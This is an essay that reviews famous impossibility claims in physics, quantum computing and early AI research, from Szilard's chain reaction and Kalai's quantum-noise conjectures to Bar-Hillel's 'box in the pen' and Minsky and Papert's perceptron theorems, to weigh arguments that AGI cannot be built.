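In 1933 nobody knew of any element that could sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Szilard patented the idea anyway and spent years looking for one. In December 1938 he told the British Admiralty, which held the patent, that it no longer seemed worth keeping. That same month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nuclei had split nearly in half, a process they called fission. As Science News recounts,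 Enrico Fermi had already split uranium in 1934 without realising it and thought he had made a heavier element. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested the right explanation at the time, but other scientists ignored her.

A chain reaction also requires each fission to release more than one neutron on average. Early in 1939, teams in Paris and New York measured the number and found that it was high enough. For the kind of uranium that splits most easily, the modern figure is about 2.4. Many neutrons go to waste, however, and in natural uranium each slow neutron absorbed by the metal produces only about 1.3 new ones. Fermi's first reactor, which started up in Chicago in December 1942, ran with a *k* of about 1.0006, meaning that each generation of neutrons was only 0.06% larger than the last. If fission released 1.7 neutrons instead of 2.4, the 1.3 would drop below 1, and no arrangement of natural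 uranium would work. Engineers would have had to separate out the rarer, more easily split kind. With fewer than one neutron per fission, even that would have failed, and Rutherford's remark might have proved correct.

Neither Rutherford nor Szilard could have calculated this number from what physicists knew in 1933. Szilard was right to look, but he was also lucky. AGI could also depend on facts of this kind, such as how much computing a machine needs to learn as efficiently as a child, and the history of nuclear power is no evidence of how they will turn out.

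### Why perpetual motion stayed impossible

In 1848 an editorial in Scientific American called flying machines and perpetual motion "very old and unfortunate acquaintances", as Ptak, a dealer in old science books, records on his blog. The comparison was fair at the time, because inventors had failed at both for centuries. In 1847 a French author had declared that a thousand fruitless attempts proved a self-propelled flying machine impossible. The Wrights flew in 1903, while perpetual motion still doesn't work, so the long record of failure at both did not show which was possible.

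A typical design for a perpetual motion machine is a wheel with hinged arms and a weight on the end of each. The arms swing outward on the side going down, which gives those weights more leverage than the ones coming up. But there are always fewer weights on the outward side, which cancels the advantage. An inventor can keep moving the hinges or adding arms, and a critic who looked for the flaw in each new version might never finish.

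No wheel driven by shifting weights can turn forever, and proving this doesn't require checking each design. When a weight *m* moves from height *h*₁ to height *h*₂, gravity does work *mg*(*h*₁ − *h*₂) on it, where *g* is the strength of gravity, whatever path the weight takes. After a full turn every weight is back at its starting height, so the total work is zero, and friction slows the wheel down. This argument covers every possible wheel, including those nobody has drawn yet, whereas Newcomb's cube law covered only enlarged copies of one design.

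Scientists relied on the impossibility of perpetual motion long before anyone stated a general law of energy. In 1586 the Flemish engineer Simon Stevin imagined a loop of fourteen equal balls hanging over a triangular block, with four balls on a long slope, two on a slope half as long, and eight hanging underneath. If the four outweighed the two, the loop would slide, but the arrangement would look the same after every step, so it would keep sliding forever. Stevin thought this absurd and concluded that four balls on the gentle slope exactly balance two on the steep one. He was right, as anyone can check with a pair of ramps. The French Academy of Sciences decided in 1775 to stop examining perpetual motion machines. Physicists worked out the conservation of energy in the 1840s, and in 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether proved that, in a very wide class of physical theories, energy is conserved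 if the laws of physics don't change over time.

The law of conservation of energy has held up despite discoveries that seemed to violate it. Newcomb wrote in 1903 that newly discovered radium, which gives off heat year after year, seemed to "embody perpetual motion itself, almost". But radium gives off heat by decaying, and half of it is gone after 1,600 years. In the 1920s, energy seemed to go missing in one kind of radioactivity, and some physicists considered giving up the law. Wolfgang Pauli suggested in 1930 that an unseen particle carried the energy away. Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected that particle, the neutrino, in the 1950s.

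Other perpetual motion machines would draw their energy from the heat of the surrounding air, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. In 1867 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell thought of a possible way around this law. A tiny being, later known as Maxwell's demon, opens a door between two sides of a box for fast molecules and shuts it against slow ones, making one side hotter without doing work. Szilard simplified this in 1929 to a box with a single molecule. Someone who knows which half holds the molecule can let it push a piston and gain a little energy from the surrounding heat. But that person must record one bit, and by Landauer's bound, erasing it before the next cycle takes at least as much energy as the piston can gain.

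Perpetual motion has stayed impossible because it would violate a law that applies to every device and that physicists test whenever they use it for anything else. A barrier in principle to AGI would require a law that applies as broadly but still permits brains to be intelligent. Nobody has proposed such a law that passes even the first tests.

### Von Neumann's proof and how physicists read it

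Even a valid proof can mislead people about what is possible. In quantum mechanics, two particles prepared in the same way can give different results when measured. Some physicists suspected that the particles differ in ways the theory leaves out, and that these differences, called hidden variables, fix every result in advance. In a 1932 book on the theory, the mathematician John von Neumann gave a proof, based on stated assumptions, that seemed to rule out hidden variables altogether.

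An electron shows how it works. Measuring its spin along any direction gives either +1 or −1, in suitable units. Let *X* be the result for a horizontal direction, *Z* for a vertical one, and *D* for the diagonal halfway between them. Quantum mechanics predicts that averages over many electrons satisfy

average of *D* = (average of *X* + average of *Z*) / √2.

Von Neumann assumed that averages always add up like this, even for imaginary groups of electrons with identical hidden variables. All the electrons in such a group give the same result, so the average is that result. *D* would have to equal (±1 ± 1)/√2, which is 0 or about ±1.41. But *D* is always +1 or −1, so no such group can exist.

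The philosopher and mathematician Grete Hermann objected in 1935 that von Neumann had not justified that assumption. The rule holds for quantum-mechanical averages, but this gives no reason to expect it to hold for single electrons. For example, if *X*, *Z* and *D* are each +1 for half the electrons and −1 for the other half, all three averages are zero and the rule holds for them, although it fails for every individual electron. Hardly any physicists noticed her criticism. For decades many believed that von Neumann had settled the question, even after David Bohm published a working hidden-variable theory in 1952.

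John Bell independently raised the same objection in a 1966 paper. He pointed out that measuring *D* requires an instrument with a different orientation, so its result need not be a combination of the results other instruments would have given. He also built a simple hidden-variable model that gives every quantum prediction for a single spin. In a 1988 interview he called von Neumann's proof foolish as well as false.

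Some philosophers have defended von Neumann against this harsh criticism. Jeffrey Bub argued in 2010 that von Neumann never meant to exclude all hidden variables. On his reading, the theorem shows that a hidden-variable theory can't keep the usual connection between physical quantities and the mathematics of quantum theory. David Mermin and Rüdiger Schack replied in 2018 that von Neumann had overlooked the problem. Both sides agree that the algebra is correct and that physicists took it to prove more than it does.

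Bell also proved an impossibility theorem of his own in 1964. Given some further assumptions, such as that experimenters can choose their measurements freely, it excludes hidden variables whose influences never travel faster than light. Many experiments have since confirmed the quantum predictions that conflict with such variables. This important impossibility was different from the one physicists had believed in for thirty years, and it doesn't exclude Bohm's theory, which allows faster-than-light influences.

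The claimed proof that AGI is intractable has a fault similar to the one in von Neumann's proof against hidden variables in quantum mechanics. Van Rooij and colleagues assume a learner that can handle every pattern a computer can generate, but nothing about human behaviour requires that. Critics pointed this out within a few months. Grete Hermann identified the fault in von Neumann's proof within three years, but her criticism had almost no effect for the next thirty.

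### Clarke's first law

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke collected failed predictions of impossibility, including Newcomb's and Bickerton's, in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). He concluded that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, but one who calls something impossible "is very probably wrong". This rule is now known as Clarke's first law.

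Clarke distinguished two ways critics go wrong. In a failure of nerve, a critic has all the facts he needs but won't accept what they imply. Newcomb had the lift of a fast-moving plane, the petrol engine and Lilienthal's landings to reason from, and Bickerton had Tsiolkovsky's equation. In a failure of imagination, a critic reasons well from the known facts but doesn't allow for a crucial one that is still unknown. Rutherford is an example, if we ignore his qualifier.

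Science News describes two claims of impossibility that proved wrong. The philosopher Auguste Comte argued in 1835 that nobody would ever know what the stars are made of, because nobody could go there. Within a few decades, astronomers were identifying elements by the exact colours in starlight. In the 1930s, Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls calculated that neutrinos pass through matter so easily that there was "no practically possible way" of observing them. They were right about how easily neutrinos pass through matter, but they didn't foresee nuclear reactors, which give off so many neutrinos that a detector can catch a few.

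Clarke's distinction between failures of nerve and failures of imagination is useful for judging a sceptic. We can identify a failure of nerve now by checking whether an argument ignores something already known, as Guerzhoy did with the Ingenia theorem. We can identify a failure of imagination only later, because it involves a fact nobody has discovered yet. Such a fact could also count against a technology, and people who expect an unknown barrier are imagining one that does. Clarke's second category therefore supports them at least as much as it supports their opponents.

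The law is also less impressive than it sounds. If a scientist says that something is possible and gives no date, waiting can never prove her wrong. A claim that something is impossible can fail on any day, and however long it lasts, people may say that the day hasn't come yet. Clarke's rule would therefore look true even if scientists were equally bad at both kinds of judgement. Perpetual motion also counts against the law, since distinguished and elderly scientists have been calling it impossible for centuries. Isaac Asimov later added the corollary that when the public rallies with great fervour to an idea that the elderly scientists reject, the scientists are probably right after all.

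### Lists of quotations

The claims about flight, rockets and nuclear power are famous because they failed. Newcomb's own writing shows how strong this selection effect is. In the same chapter, he dismissed a proposal to make a balloon by pumping the air out of a thin hollow vessel, because no known substance would withstand the pressure. Francesco Lana de Terzi, a Jesuit, had designed such an airship in 1670, using copper spheres. Lana worried mainly that God would never allow it to succeed, since no city would be safe from it.

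Newcomb's dismissal of the vacuum balloon is far less well known than what he said about aeroplanes, but it still stands. For an evacuated sphere to float, the ratio of its wall thickness to its radius can be at most about *ρ*ₐ/(3*ρ*ₛ), where *ρ*ₐ is the density of air and *ρ*ₛ that of the wall. This is about 1/7,000 for aluminium. According to the standard formula for thin shells, such an aluminium sphere would crumple at about 2% of atmospheric pressure, and a diamond one at about a fifth. Making the sphere larger doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same. Engineers have since suggested walls with a honeycomb core that might be stiff enough, but nobody has flown one.

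His 1901 article also describes an expedition to Texas, paid for by Congress, to make rain by setting off explosives in the sky. Supporters ridiculed the scientists who called the idea absurd. The scientists were right, but lists of famous predictions omit theirs.

A list made by looking for errors can't show how common errors are. If experts had declared 100 inventions impossible, a collector could fill a page with 10 mistaken quotations whether 10 or 90 of the inventions later worked. Science News remarks that it isn't hard to find enough failures for a top ten. Christopher Cerf and Victor Navasky found enough for a book, *The Experts Speak* (1984), which according to the Czech site is one of the places that printed Kelvin's unsourced line. Collectors also want good stories, so they have little reason to check the wording or keep qualifiers such as Rutherford's.

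Failed optimistic predictions get less attention than failed claims of impossibility, but there have been many. Aviation Quotations includes Lord Byron, who supposed in 1822 that people would soon travel by air instead of sea and eventually reach the Moon, and Victor Hugo, who wrote in 1864 that the balloon would make armies vanish. A chart of the future in Clarke's own book showed people colonising other planets by about 2000.

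A few researchers have been more systematic, scoring all the forecasts from one source. In 2002 Richard Albright published an evaluation of 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had said in 1967 were very likely to arrive before the end of the century. A panel judged that fewer than half of the forecasts were good and on time, compared with about 80% of those about computers and communications. In 2022 Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin scored predictions by Clarke, Asimov and Robert Heinlein and found a mixed record.

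These studies cover technologies that people expected to arrive. They suggest that confident forecasts often fail, or at least run late, which gives some support to doubts about predicted dates. They provide little evidence about impossibility, because a late invention may still arrive. Nobody seems to have done a similar study of claims that something could never be done. A researcher would need to choose a source in advance, such as every volume of one engineering journal from 1850 to 1950, record each claim of impossibility and the reason given, and only then find out which inventions had worked. The hardest part might be deciding what to count, since most impossible inventions are so obviously hopeless that no expert bothers to write about them.

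## What does the dispute over quantum computers show?

Some serious scientists expect an undiscovered principle to stop quantum computers, although accepted physics allows them. This expectation closely resembles the view that an unknown barrier will stop AGI. Experimenters have begun to test part of the claim about quantum computers.

### How a quantum computer works

The basic unit of a quantum computer is the qubit, which might be an atom, a photon or a small superconducting circuit. Its state consists of two numbers called amplitudes, *a* for 0 and *b* for 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |*a*|² and 1 with probability |*b*|².

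Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative, so they can cancel. One common operation, the Hadamard gate, replaces a qubit's amplitudes *a* and *b* with (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*a* − *b*)/√2. A qubit that is definitely 0 has amplitudes 1 and 0. After one Hadamard gate, both amplitudes are 1/√2, so a measurement would give 0 or 1 with equal probability. Tossing a coin a second time would leave the outcome random, but applying a second Hadamard gate, without a measurement in between, returns *a* to 1 and *b* to 0, so a measurement is certain to give 0.

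A set of *n* qubits has 2*ⁿ* amplitudes, one for each string of *n* bits. A measurement reveals only one string, so a useful algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that factors large numbers this way. It would break much of today's encryption, and nobody knows a comparably fast method for ordinary computers.

### Noise and the threshold theorem

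If anything in the surroundings records whether the qubit is 0 or 1 between the two Hadamard gates, the amplitudes no longer cancel and the result is random. Imprecise gates cause errors too. Aaronson (2024) gives an accuracy of about 99.7% in *The Google Willow thing* for one type of two-qubit gate on Willow, a chip Google announced in December 2024. At that rate, a run of 1,000 gates finishes without an error only about 5% of the time, and a run of 10,000 almost never does.

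An ordinary computer can protect a digit by storing three copies and taking a majority vote. If each copy is wrong 1% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and reading a qubit destroys its superposition. Quantum error correction avoids both problems by spreading one logical qubit over several physical qubits and checking only whether they match. Suppose three qubits have amplitude *a* for 000 and *b* for 111. If the middle one flips, they have *a* for 010 and *b* for 101. In both cases the middle qubit differs from its neighbours, so the computer can flip it back without revealing anything about *a* or *b*.

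This repetition code misses errors that change the sign of *b*. The surface code catches both kinds. It uses a grid of *d* × *d* qubits to hold the data and another *d*² − 1 to check them, where *d* is called the distance. The logical error rate is roughly proportional to

(*p*/*p*ₜ)^((*d* + 1)/2),

where *p* is the physical error rate and *p*ₜ is a threshold of about 1%. If *p* is half the threshold, raising the distance by two halves the logical error rate, and ten such steps cut it about a thousandfold. If *p* is twice the threshold, each step doubles the error rate, because the added qubits cause more errors than the code can correct.

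The threshold theorem shows that, below some physical error rate, larger codes can make logical errors as rare as anyone likes. According to Quantum Frontiers' *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025), researchers had firmly established this by late 1996, provided that the noise is not too strongly correlated. The theorem also assumes that quantum mechanics is correct. Sceptics differ in which of these conditions, if any, they doubt.

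### Levin on tiny amplitudes

Leonid Levin, who helped found the theory of NP-hard problems, doubts that quantum mechanics is accurate enough for quantum computing. If 1,000 qubits are in an equal superposition of all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, each amplitude is 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹, so its first non-zero digit is in the 151st decimal place. In *Polynomial Time and Extravagant Models* (2003), Levin points out that nobody has seen a physical law hold to more than about a dozen decimals. He adds that a computer can't be shielded from neutrinos or gravitational waves, and error correction may not be able to handle their effects.

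Aaronson replied in *PHYS771 Lecture 14* that tiny numbers are common. Any particular sequence of 1,000 coin tosses has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, yet probability theory doesn't break down. A student objected that only one sequence of tosses happens, whereas all the amplitudes might matter because they interfere. Aaronson then suggested sending 1,000 photons through a half-silvered mirror. Their joint state has amplitudes as small as the ones Levin worries about, and hardly anyone doubts that physicists can prepare it. But each photon also has its own simple state. Levin accepts that a few short numbers may describe such cases, but doubts that they can describe the states needed for factoring.

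Aaronson's stronger reply is that quantum mechanics is linear, so small errors add up instead of multiplying. If each of 100 gates introduces an error of at most 1 in 10,000, the total error is at most about 1 in 100, however many amplitudes there are. Engineers therefore don't need to control anything to the 151st decimal place. This answers the practical objection, but not the suspicion that nature departs from linearity.

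Levin also challenged the idea that physicists would benefit either way, by getting a working machine or by discovering a flaw in quantum mechanics. He imagined a computer that works with a few qubits and then stops improving. To find the flaw, physicists would want to check the machine's state, but he calculated that recognising a typical state of 1,000 qubits would take a device larger than the universe, so they might never learn why the computer had failed. His point applies to unknown barriers in general, because running into one doesn't necessarily reveal what it is.

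### Kalai on correlated noise

The Israeli mathematician Gil Kalai accepts quantum mechanics but questions the threshold theorem's assumptions about noise, as Grete Hermann questioned an assumption in von Neumann's proof. In *Perpetual Motion of The 21st Century?*, Kalai and Harrow (2012) debated his conjectures. One is that a logical qubit's error rate never falls below some fixed amount, however many physical qubits protect it. Another is that errors tend to occur together in entangled qubits, whose joint state can't be described one qubit at a time.

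Such clustering would be disastrous for error correction. Suppose each of 100 qubits has a 1% chance of an error in each round. If the errors are independent, ten or more occur together less than once in ten million rounds. If they are perfectly synchronised, all 100 qubits fail together about once in 100 rounds. Both cases average one error per round, but no code could recover from all 100 qubits failing at once.

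Kalai (2026), in *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Physical Cat States*, explains what this means for two qubits. Engineers can entangle qubits 1 and 3 indirectly by running a gate on 1 and 2, running another on 2 and 3, and then measuring 2. Suppose each gate has probability *t* of scrambling both its qubits. In standard models, 1 and 3 both get scrambled only if both gates fail, which has a probability of about *t*². Kalai conjectures that the true probability is close to *t*. He takes *t* to be around 0.005 for good superconducting gates, so the probability he conjectures is about 200 times the standard one.

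Kalai worked backwards from the kind of noise that would defeat error correction, and conjectured that such noise exists in nature. He readily admits this, and writes that the conjecture alone gives nobody a reason to change their mind about quantum computers. He proposes no single physical mechanism, and expects the cause to vary from one kind of machine to another.

Aram Harrow, a quantum computing researcher, replied that any argument of this sort must also explain why ordinary computers work, since they too run on noisy parts. Kalai's conjectures allow ordinary information to survive noise but not quantum information, and he gives no physical reason for the difference. Kalai and Greg Kuperberg later proved that error correction can work despite some noise that spreads like a disease. Kuperberg thought this answered Kalai's scepticism, but Kalai disagreed.

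Kalai's second argument, developed with Guy Kindler, doesn't depend on unusual noise. They argue that quantum computers without error correction can do only very simple calculations, which ordinary computers can easily reproduce. Kalai infers that such machines can never beat ordinary computers. He thinks error correction good enough for large quantum computers is even harder to achieve, so he concludes that it is also out of reach. In an April 2026 interview with Yuval Boger, he predicted that efforts to reduce gate errors "will hit a wall".

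### Dyakonov and the donkey

The physicist Mikhail Dyakonov expects quantum computing to fail even if no principle forbids it. In *Happy New Year! My response to M. I. Dyakonov*, Aaronson quotes him comparing the field to Nasreddin, who in an old story promises a sultan that he will teach a donkey to read. Dyakonov writes that a modern Nasreddin could say that no theorem forbids donkeys to read, so failing to teach one would reveal new laws of nature. He thought the field was nearing its end because "20 years is a typical lifetime of any big bubble in science".

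His main technical complaint was that nobody can control a continuous quantity perfectly, so even the physical states that represent 0 and 1 will drift. Aaronson answered that if the drift is small enough, error correction can treat it as another source of noise. He also replied to the donkey comparison, saying that a sensible researcher who made no progress would try other animals or build a reading machine. He accepted that some tasks may be impossible for reasons too messy to state, but thought the way to find out was to keep trying.

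Dyakonov wrongly predicted that the field would soon end, but his doubt is harder to refute than Levin's or Kalai's because it requires no new physics. Even Harrow, commenting on the blog post *Threading the needle of mathematical consistency*, said he would be far less confident in disputing a claim that quantum computers will never make economic sense. The post compares that possibility to the slow progress of fusion power.

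### Aaronson's offer and his dividing line

The debate between Kalai and Harrow led Aaronson to offer $100,000 in February 2012 for a demonstration that large-scale quantum computing is impossible in the physical world. He says in *Whether or not God plays dice, I do* that the offer lasts until his death and that he decides who wins. He advises claimants to convince most physicists first.

One critic compared Aaronson's prize to one for proving that Bigfoot doesn't exist. Aaronson replied that Bigfoot's existence depends on what happened to evolve on Earth, whereas quantum computing depends on the laws of physics. A new law could rule it out, as relativity rules out signals faster than light. His example of a winning entry is a new theory that experiments force physicists to accept. It would agree with quantum mechanics wherever people have tested it, but make nature easy for ordinary computers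 to simulate. Even proof that gravity collapses superpositions, as Penrose proposed, would not automatically win, because error correction might fix the resulting errors.

Aaronson said he would be honoured to pay, because the winner would have made one of the great discoveries in physics. In the comments on Aaronson's *Zork’s bloogorithm*, Kalai agreed that the impossibility of quantum computers would require a profoundly different understanding of quantum mechanics. Aaronson says he would welcome such a discovery but doesn't expect one, and he doesn't claim that needing one makes impossibility absurd.

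He also asks sceptics where the barrier lies. Physicists already prepare some quantum states, and Shor's algorithm needs others, so a sceptic should name a property that separates the two. In 2004 Aaronson called such a property a Sure/Shor separator, because it would divide the states we are sure we can make from those that suffice for Shor's algorithm. The obvious candidates fail. Tiny amplitudes don't separate them, because the 1,000 photons have those. The number of particles doesn't either, because experimenters have put molecules of 60 carbon atoms and electric currents involving billions of electrons into superpositions. In Windows on Theory's *The different forms of quantum computing skepticism*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak wrote that Kalai had come closest to offering an alternative theory, but that he found it unconvincing because it seemed to require physical behaviour to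 depend on which particles belong to the same computer. Kalai rejects that reading, saying that the physical steps needed to create entanglement also create correlated noise.

### The results from Willow

Before Willow, adding qubits to an error-correcting code usually raised its error rate, according to the American Physical Society (2024). Google's *Suppressing quantum errors by scaling a surface code logical qubit* (2022) reported a tiny drop in the error rate, from 3.028% per cycle at distance 3 to 2.914% at distance 5.

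The improvement on Willow was much larger. Google's *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (*Nature*, December 2024) reports that each increase of two in code distance cut the error rate by a factor of 2.14. At distance 7, with 101 qubits, the error rate was 0.143% per cycle. The logical qubit lasted 291 microseconds on average, 2.4 times as long as its best physical qubit.

Many useful algorithms need error rates below 10⁻¹⁰. If the factor of 2.14 continued to hold, reaching that rate would take 22 more steps, to distance 51, with about 5,200 physical qubits per logical qubit. Aaronson also noted that Google had made only one logical qubit and had not tried to calculate with it. He estimated that breaking standard encryption would take at least 4,000 logical qubits and easily more than a million physical ones.

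Google also looked for a floor below which error rates would not fall. It used repetition codes, which can reach much lower error rates because they correct only one kind of error. In 2022 the floor was about 10⁻⁶ per cycle, caused by rare high-energy impacts that disturbed many qubits at once. Redesigned circuits largely fixed this and lowered the floor to about 10⁻¹⁰. The remaining errors came in bursts about once an hour, each affecting around 30 neighbouring qubits, and the team did not know the cause. An unexplained floor is the kind of evidence a sceptic would look for, but engineers were able to deal with the cause of the first one.

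Other teams have since crossed the threshold. In 2025 a Harvard-led group using up to 448 atoms reported a surface code running 2.14 times below the threshold, the same factor as Google's. A Chinese group using superconducting qubits reported a factor of 1.40 for codes up to distance 7. In October 2025 IonQ reported two-qubit gates with 99.99% accuracy, so the limit Kalai predicts on reducing gate errors had not appeared by then. *An Overview of Josephson Junctions Based QPUs* (2025) concludes that Google's result confirms the threshold theorem for superconducting hardware, but that useful algorithms still need error rates several orders of magnitude lower.

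### What made Kalai's version testable

Kalai first responded to Willow by saying he hadn't studied the new claims but that people should treat Google's claims with caution. By March 2026 he accepted that the results for distances 3, 5 and 7 seem, at least superficially, to be in tension with his conjecture about entangled qubits. A month later he told Boger that the results were "not strong enough so far to refute my theory" and that someone should check them carefully. He has asked to discuss the experiment with Google, as he did with its 2019 claim to have outperformed ordinary computers. He and his colleagues think that the 2019 claim may have been flawed.

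Kalai (2026), in *Scott Aaronson’s View of my View About Quantum Computing*, quotes Aaronson as saying that Kalai's path to being right has been "getting narrower and narrower". Aaronson's main evidence is that the accuracy of large circuits falls just as it would if each gate failed independently. Kalai replies that this measures how often a circuit runs without any error, not how errors cluster when they occur. He is right that these are different questions, but the error-correction results are better evidence against him, because a code's performance depends directly on how errors cluster.

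His second argument is easier to refute because, as he told Boger, it is wrong if Google's 2019 claim stands. Newer claims of this kind are hard to confirm, since ordinary computers cannot directly check the hardest calculations. In *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail*, Aaronson has since listed some strong candidates for verifiable results, including simulations of how electrons behave in a simplified material.

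Experiments on small machines can test Kalai's conjecture about entangled qubits. As early as 2012 he stressed that he was not predicting a mysterious breakdown in large computers, and he now says the effect should appear with hundreds of gates, or perhaps tens. He has also estimated its size, and he proposes adding the extra noise to a standard model and seeing what amount fits the data best. If careful experiments find far less than he predicts, the conjecture is wrong. Without the estimate, he could respond to every negative result by saying the effect was a little weaker. His conjecture about a minimum error rate has this problem, because he has never said how low the minimum might be.

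An unknown barrier would still be possible. Aaronson says that any fundamental obstacle must now be something nobody has foreseen, perhaps a change in the laws of physics that appears with millions of gates but not with thousands. Google's results provide little evidence about such an obstacle, and only larger machines could test for it.

Doubts about AGI differ from doubts about quantum computers in two ways. Sceptics of quantum computing could point out that nobody had ever seen a large quantum computer, whereas brains already show that general intelligence is physically possible. But quantum engineers can use a theorem to work out how good their parts must be, and they can measure how far they are from that standard. AGI researchers have no comparable theorem, so they can't tell how much work remains, even when they make steady progress.

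## What became of the limits predicted for AI?

Researchers have predicted limits for AI since the 1950s, and some named a task they thought no machine would manage. Enough time has passed to check many of these predictions. The ones discussed here are famous, so we can't use them to estimate how often such predictions fail, but we can see which reasons held up.

### Bar-Hillel and the box in the pen

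The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was one of the first people to work full time on machine translation. By 1960 he had concluded that fully automatic, high-quality translation was a dream that "will not come true in the foreseeable future". Bar-Hillel (1960) explained why in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, using the example of a boy called John who is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen."

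Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work out the meaning of "pen" in a sentence about a toy box in a pen. The word can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. French has a different word for each, so a translator must choose. People choose the playpen without thinking because they know that a toy box fits inside a playpen and not inside a writing pen. Grammar and dictionaries don't contain this knowledge.

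Bar-Hillel was arguing partly against the mathematician Warren Weaver, who had suggested in 1949 that a program could work out what a word means by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for readers who understand what they read. He compared "The pen was in the inkstand" with "The inkstand was in the pen". The neighbouring words are the same, but the pen is a writing tool in the first sentence and probably a playpen in the second. A program that chose the writing tool whenever it found "inkstand" nearby would misread the second sentence.

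Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually asked why nobody could give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that it would need a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical". Even that would not be enough, because people know, in a sense, infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them. Bar-Hillel granted that a machine might do the same, but knew of no serious proposal for making one do so.

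He also warned against assuming that a program that does 80% of the job is nearly finished. He thought the rest would take many times the effort and a few per cent would stay out of reach permanently. Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that it seemed quite certain to him and a growing minority that the quality of automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts.

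This prediction looked right for about half a century. Programs built from dictionaries and hand-written rules had trouble with this sort of sentence, as did later programs that counted which phrases tend to match in translated documents. Today's language models translate the passage correctly. In 2012 researchers proposed a test made of similar puzzles, such as what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", and by 2019 language models were answering about 90% of them correctly.

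Bar-Hillel was right that good translation needs knowledge of the world, but he assumed that people would have to supply it deliberately, in the form of an encyclopedia. Nobody wrote one for the "networks" that learned to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. They picked up many facts about the sizes and uses of things because those facts help with prediction. His practical advice that machines should produce drafts and people should correct them has lasted better, and translation agencies still work that way when a mistake in a contract or a medical leaflet would be serious.

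### Minsky, Papert and the exclusive or

A perceptron is a simple neural network that multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results, and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold. Frank Rosenblatt developed perceptrons in the late 1950s, and they attracted attention because they could learn by adjusting their weights after each mistake.

A perceptron that weighs two inputs separately can't learn the exclusive or, usually written XOR. The right answer is yes if exactly one of the inputs is 1, and no if both are 0 or both are 1. Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *θ*. The perceptron then has to meet four conditions:

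- If both inputs are 0, the total is 0 and the answer is no, so 0 ≤ *θ*.
- If only the first is 1, the answer is yes, so *a* > *θ*.
- If only the second is 1, the answer is yes, so *b* > *θ*.
- If both are 1, the answer is no, so *a* + *b* ≤ *θ*.

The two middle conditions imply that *a* + *b* is greater than 2*θ*. Since *θ* is not negative, 2*θ* is at least *θ*, so *a* + *b* is greater than *θ*. That contradicts the last condition, so no amount of training can find weights that work.

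The AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert (1969) proved a series of results like this in *Perceptrons*. One shows that a perceptron whose detectors each cover only a small patch of a picture cannot tell whether a figure is all in one piece. They drew a long figure that is connected only when exactly one of its two ends is altered. Altering either end alone must therefore add enough evidence to change the perceptron's answer from no to yes. Altering both ends adds both amounts, so the perceptron again answers yes, although the figure is now in two pieces. No detector covers both ends, so none can correct the mistake. The proof has the same structure as the one for XOR.

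A second layer solves XOR. One unit adds the inputs and fires if the total is above 0.5, meaning at least one input is 1. Another fires if the total is above 1.5, meaning both are 1. A final unit subtracts the second signal from the first and fires if the result is above 0.5. People knew in 1969 that networks with more layers could do more, but nobody had an efficient way to train them.

Minsky and Papert's theorems didn't cover those larger networks. In a passage from the book that Quotewise reproduces, they wrote of "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". They called it an important research problem to explain or reject that judgment, and allowed that someone might discover a powerful theorem about how such networks learn. Many readers missed the distinction between the theorems and the judgment. According to the university course notes *Minsky and Papert’s Analysis*, funding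 agencies got the message that perceptrons don't work. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, wrote that people took the book as proof that neural networks were dead, when he and Minsky had demonstrated much less. He accepted that the book had misled readers by suggesting that one-layer networks were central to the field.

By then researchers had found a practical way to train several layers, by working backwards from the errors to adjust every weight. A network with a hidden layer learned XOR after 2,232 training cycles. Papert wondered whether to be more impressed that it had learned at all or that it had learned so slowly, and he thought claims about powerful new networks were seriously exaggerated. Developers now use a descendant of this method to train large language models.

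O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls the remark about sterility the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. That is harsh, because Minsky and Papert labelled the remark as a guess and invited others to test it. Their theorems are still true. Much of the damage came from readers who applied a sound result to cases it didn't cover, as also happened with von Neumann's proof about hidden variables.

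### Dreyfus and Lighthill

Most AI researchers in the 1960s built programs from explicit rules and facts. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked this approach in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation and in his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that people handle everyday situations by seeing at once what matters, as a good driver or chess player does, rather than by following rules. He thought no list of rules could replace this ability, because someone who follows a rule also has to know when it applies. For example, drivers should stop at a red light unless a police officer waves them through, but that exception doesn't apply if the officer is waving at someone else.

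This was a good criticism of the methods used at the time. The Cyc project began in 1984 as an attempt to write down common sense by hand. Its staff entered millions of statements over several decades without producing anything close to general intelligence. Researchers eventually made much more progress on recognising faces and understanding speech by having programs learn from examples.

Dreyfus was less successful when he discussed particular abilities. He emphasised how badly computers played chess, but in 1967 he lost to a program called Mac Hack. Thirty years later, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. Dreyfus later took neural networks more seriously because they don't need explicit rules, but he doubted they would generalise as people do without something like a human body and human needs. Language models have no body and still generalise well enough to discuss almost any subject.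 His doubt may be more justified for physical skills, such as tidying an unfamiliar house.

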